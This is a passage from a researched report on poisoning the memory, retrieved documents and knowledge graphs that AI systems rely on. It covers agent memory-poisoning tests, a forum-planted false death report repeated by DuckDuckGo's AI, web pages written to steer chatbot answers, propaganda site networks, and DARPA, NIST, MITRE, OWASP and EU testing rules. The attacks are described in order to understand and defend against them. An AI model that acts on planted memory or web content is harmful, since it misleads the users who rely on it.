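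In *MemPoison* (2026), memory poisoning corrupted 55% to 67% of responses from ten undefended agents. Cleaning the memory reduced the average to 27%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. Cleaning worked less well when the attack was harder to recognise, with success rates ranging from 8% at the easiest of three levels to 37% at the hardest. Poison that arrived from tools or other agents did more damage than poison in a user's own messages.

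An assistant could also record where each memory came from and refuse to treat a note taken from a web page as the user's own wish. This would help against the documents in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, but it would not stop the marketing buttons unless the assistant also distinguished prompts the user typed from prompts that came from a link.

### A false report of a president's death

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent absurd claims and discuss them as fact in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The forum started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members. Their favourite claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and in a later version, Vance infected Trump.

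Another source was a site called WKNA49, which published the story as news in an article dated 7 June. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) calls it a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. Jezebel's description fits better, since the WKNA49 article claimed that Vance's bite would confer "superpowers". The site may have copied the story without intending to fool a search engine.

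The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report, about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, did not mention Trump. According to DuckDuckGo's help page, its Search Assist feature writes short answers from web pages and links to one or two of them. Two links can look like independent confirmation, even though in this case the WKNA49 article was false and the ABC report was irrelevant.

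The model took its main claim from a web page, although some coverage called the answer a hallucination, meaning something that a model made up. The model did misuse the ABC report. The system probably looked up the article on the web rather than learning the claim from training data poisoned by the forum, because the answer cited the article and appeared within 18 days of its publication.

The technology site Futurism found the error. Its screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he died. Few accurate pages would match those words, so the false article had little competition. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised updates. The company uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026).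 A better model might have rejected the story as absurd, but it would have had more trouble with a plausible lie from the same site.

Reddit's response is difficult to assess because the figures it gave cover the whole site. A spokesperson said that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments (Gray, 2026, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*). The forum still had 46,000 followers in August, two months after the incident.

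### Web pages written to steer AI answers

In February 2026, BBC journalist Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he had posted an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. The article took only 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT and two Google products were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

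This demonstration on live systems was easy because nobody else had written about the subject. Companies use the same method for profit. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he began after a tip that people were doing this across the internet. Often, a company publishes an article that lists the best products of some kind and puts its own first.

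Google has begun to act against this. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by Ray, a search consultant, which found that by October Google's AI Overviews cited self-ranking lists 38% less often. Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% did not mention the company that wrote the list.

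The company did appear in the other 17% of such answers. Some of those mentions will have been deserved, because a company that ranks itself first may make a good product. This makes a blanket ban difficult, and a search engine has no simple way to tell an honest list from a dishonest one. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports on an interview in which Mueller, who works at Google, said he expects Google's systems to catch up with these tactics eventually.

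### Networks of false news sites

Political propagandists can do the same on a much larger scale. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims in many languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, so NewsGuard concluded that the articles were really aimed at AI systems. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers.

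Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLM grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of those references appeared in answers to questions that reliable news outlets had barely covered.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Its figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to an ordinary user's experience. The second study also suggests that reliable sources could help by publishing on neglected subjects, which doesn't depend on detecting lies. Neither study can establish what the network's owners intended, and a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found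 it somewhere else.

### Vandalism of public knowledge graphs

In all these cases, the false claim was in text. Wikidata also lets anyone edit its triples. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) searched Wikidata's revision history and found more than 100,000 cases of vandalism among 24 million manual edits, or about 0.4%. Of these cases, 58% affected text such as names and descriptions, and the rest affected structured content such as triples. The study counted only edits that trusted editors had rolled back, so it leaves out any falsehood that nobody caught.

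The same group's *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2016) presented a detector that uses the content of an edit and its context, including who made it. Its AUC was 0.991, compared with 0.865 for the rule-based filter Wikidata was using. Even so, wrongly flagging 1% of the good edits in that history would produce about 240,000 false alarms, more than twice the number of known cases of vandalism.

The detector also relied heavily on the editor's identity. In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (2019), Heindorf and colleagues found that it gave harmless edits by anonymous and new users far higher vandalism scores than harmless edits by established users. Their fairer version had a somewhat lower AUC of 0.963. Judging the editor is a form of filtering by source, which elsewhere has worked better than judging content, but a patient attacker could first build a good record with honest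 edits. These studies are also several years old and concern vandals, many of whom make no effort to hide, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adds one plausible false triple about an obscure company.

Other systems copy public data, so a false entry can spread before an editor removes it. In May 2018, Google's search page listed "Nazism" among the ideologies of the California Republican Party. Vice News reported the error, and Google removed the entry, blaming vandalism of Wikipedia. An operator who imports Wikidata once a month may also keep a false triple for weeks after volunteers have deleted it from the source.

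There appears to be no public report of an outsider corrupting a company's private knowledge graph to change its software's conclusions. In the code-graph case, the researchers planted the false records themselves. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because the known incidents were discovered in ways that would rarely reveal one. Journalists noticed the rabies story because it was ridiculous and anyone could search for it. If a false triple led a security analyst to choose the wrong remedy, the analyst would probably blame the remedy rather than the graph.

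## Military test programmes, standards and law

Operators often discover poisoning only by accident, so deliberate tests are a better guide to a system's security than recorded incidents. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run several test programmes, and standards bodies and legislators have begun to list the attacks an AI system should withstand. Most of this work concerns neural networks that classify images or steer vehicles, and little of it covers stored facts a system looks up.

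### GARD: defences against published attacks

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) invited researchers to join a four-year programme. At the time, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and attackers soon found ways around them. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test them. GARD covered poisoned training data as well as altered inputs. Every team had to work on still images and on audio or video; text was optional, and graphs were not included.

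DARPA scored a defence by the share of lost accuracy that it restored, and by how it compared with an existing defence:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the system's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is its accuracy under attack with the existing one. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% without an attack, 10% under attack with no defence, 38% with the existing defence and 66% with the new one. The new defence restores 56 of the 80 lost points, so the DFOM is 56/80, or 0.7. The existing defence restores 28 points, so the DIBD is 56/28, or 2. These two values were the thresholds for images in the second phase.

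For the final phase, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.95 and, for audio and video, a DIBD above 100. A DIBD that high is possible only if the existing defence restores less than about 1% of the lost accuracy.

Such scores depend on the strength of the attack. GARD used published attacks, which the evaluators could adapt to new conditions, and did not allow teams to develop new ones. The final phase included attackers with full knowledge of the model, which made the test harder. But a defence that withstands published attacks may still fail against one tailored to it, as Mujkanovic and colleagues found with graph defences.

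By March 2024, GARD was winding down and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A DARPA official said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". The agency does not appear to have published the teams' final scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team reached 0.95. It did release software and data, listed on its *GARD* page, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to attack and defend their own models.

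Some of the research that GARD helped to fund is also public, including *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which developed the method of voting among separately trained models that Gosch, Chen and colleagues later adapted to graphs. With 50 models trained on a total of 50,000 small photographs, half of the test images had a guarantee against nine inserted or deleted training images, and overall accuracy was 70%. With 250 models, the guarantee fell to five images and accuracy to 56%. The method did much better on handwritten digits, an easier task, where half of the test images had a guarantee against 448 such changes and accuracy was 96%.

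*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested six attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions. The strongest attack on a pre-trained model succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the model, but in only 8.5% when the victim used a different model. When the researchers trained models from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned, five of the six attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials and the sixth in 26%. Another attack succeeded only 7% of the time if the target image was flipped left to right.

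These results show that an attack's reported success can depend heavily on the design of the test. They are less reassuring about knowledge graphs, because the image attacks rely on small pixel changes that affect each model differently, whereas every agent that retrieves a false database record gets the same false information.

### ANSR: assured neuro-symbolic systems

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) is the closest of the three to symbolic reasoning. When DARPA (2022) launched it, it argued that symbolic systems "can be assured" but cope badly with real-world uncertainty, while machine learning lacks transparency and robustness. ANSR aims to combine the two. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selection of research teams. The programme has four teams and three phases, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake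 Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*.

According to DARPA's *ANSR* page, a trustworthy system must be robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", have an assurance framework that gathers and analyses evidence about its safety, and behave predictably with respect to a specification. The programme's hypothesis is that adding symbolic knowledge will make inference more robust. The experiments on logic programs only partly support this, since rules stopped an attack when they excluded the attacker's chosen answer but did little when they allowed that answer.

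The page gives no test results and does not specify whether "adversarial perturbations" include changes to the system's facts and rules. If they cover only inputs such as camera images, a system could meet the first condition and still follow a rule an attacker had altered.

### SABER: attacks on vehicles and drones

DARPA's newest programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had demonstrated practical adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA's *SABER* page therefore describes the security risks of battlefield AI systems as largely unknown.

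The red team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone in realistic military settings. It can combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. Bastian's slides mark eight points of attack, including breaking into a database to poison data, tampering with the model and manipulating the surroundings the system will later learn from. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and that testers must consider the whole pipeline.

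Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments, so the red team can improve its attacks between them. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will work with four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". These exercises are much closer to an adaptive attack than GARD's tests, which relied on published methods.

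DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. DARPA's goal is for R to be 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 metres per second to 6, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, R is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. If the red team then halves its time and cost, R rises by 29% to 1 / 0.425, or about 2.4, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than it did before. A cheaper attack is a danger because more enemies can afford it, but a commander would need to see P separately to know how much damage to expect.

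SABER's findings will go to the vehicles' developers, but DARPA states that the programme "is not interested in defense". The programme will test poisoned data pipelines, though DARPA does not guarantee that developers will retrain their systems on the poisoned data, and without retraining a planted backdoor would never enter the model.

No SABER results are public yet. The programme is classified Secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million award in February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), and the contract is due to end in January 2028 (HigherGov, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

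The programme also excludes language models, which the Army is beginning to use for network defence. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes plans for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. It quotes an Army official who worried that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October a task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. An enemy who could plant false records in the data these agents read might mislead them in the same way as the agents that queried the code graph.

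### The National Academies on Air Force testing

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on how the US Air Force tests AI, covers a wider range of attacks than the DARPA programmes do. It defines AI corruption as any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that leads to harms such as missing, inaccurate or misleading results. Adding a false triple to a knowledge graph would fit that definition.

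The committee calls backdoors "particularly insidious" and considers testing for every possible trigger intractable. It therefore recommends making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the running system for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. Testers would trigger a simulated backdoor to check that the monitoring detects it. Such monitoring would probably miss an attack meant to cause only one wrong answer, because average performance would hardly change.

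The study also found that benchmark datasets were inadequate for simulating real attacks and that defences designed for known attacks did not work against new ones. The committee wanted red teams to study both enemies who break into Air Force computers and those who use camouflage and deception to influence what a model learns without breaking in.

Its main security recommendation was to apply zero trust to all Air Force AI systems, so that every user, device and program must prove its identity and gets only the access it needs. The committee believed this would cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too optimistic for systems that learn from public data, which the committee places outside the protected boundary. Zero trust would help more with the code graph, since it would replace the shared login with separate, limited permissions.

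The committee also judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the Air Force, although it acknowledged that attacks designed on a more accessible model can transfer to the target. Many attacks on symbolic systems do not require such access. The attackers in the GraphRAG and code-graph studies needed only to add a document or change a record.

SABER is the clearest response so far to the call for red teams. When it began recruiting in March 2025, two years after the study, Bastian still stated in slides that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist" and that there were no suitable testing grounds, adequate tools or guidelines for certifying such teams. Yet a Defense Department directive had required realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including "potential adversary action", since January 2023.

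### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

Civilian organisations have published voluntary guidance for developers. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is the most candid about what defences can achieve. It warns about broken defences and the difficulty of detection, and explains that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, so an organisation may have to choose between accuracy and robustness. It uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on training, and classes poisoned documents in RAG systems as a form of indirect prompt injection. A developer who reads only the part on poisoning could therefore miss the attacks most relevant to GraphRAG.

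MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. In 2025 it added entries for poisoned RAG data and poisoned agent memory. These entries cover much of what happens when an attacker plants text for a language model to read later, but they fit less well when an attacker writes false records directly into a structured database, as in the code-graph study.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, includes "memory and context poisoning". This category is a better match because it covers stored information that an agent retrieves and reuses, whether or not the attacker hides an instruction in it. Both lists can help a developer decide what to test, but neither sets a level of resistance that a system must reach.

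### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

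The Act's definition of AI can include symbolic systems, since its recitals mention approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. But Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, which does not cover a false triple in a graph that the system queries but was not trained on. The general duty to resist tampering should still apply. It is less clear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes an employee who misuses a valid login.

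Many of the systems in the earlier examples fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's graph classifier would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as the vehicles in SABER.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The rules were delayed partly because the supporting standards were late. A developer who follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that a system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies were still drafting one on AI cybersecurity when the Commission proposed the delay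 in November 2025. Without such a standard, developers have to decide for themselves which attacks to test for and how much resistance is enough.

### What counts as an adequate test

| Source | Attacks | What to test | How often | Facts looked up at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Published | A model and its defence | Twice a year during the programme | Not a focus |
| SABER | New and improving | A whole vehicle and its data pipeline | Four times per exercise | Not a focus |
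| National Academies | Known and new | Components and the whole system | Throughout the system's life | Included in its broad definition |
| NIST taxonomy | Tailored to the defence | Mainly models and their defences | No schedule | Covered for RAG |
| EU AI Act | Lists types, sets no test | The whole system | Must stay secure throughout its life | Not named, but within the general duty |

The table omits ANSR because DARPA's programme page does not describe its tests. It also omits ATLAS and OWASP's list because neither defines any tests.

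Repeated testing matters especially for symbolic systems because their facts keep changing. A knowledge graph that passed a test in January may take in a forged document in February without any change to the software. Testing the whole system matters too, since a test of the language model alone would not reveal that every employee can edit the database the model reads.

SABER has the most demanding method but applies it to vehicles and drones. An operator could use the same approach on a code graph by giving a red team an ordinary employee's login and asking it to change an agent's answer about a chosen function. The team would then try again after each fix, knowing everything the operator had changed.
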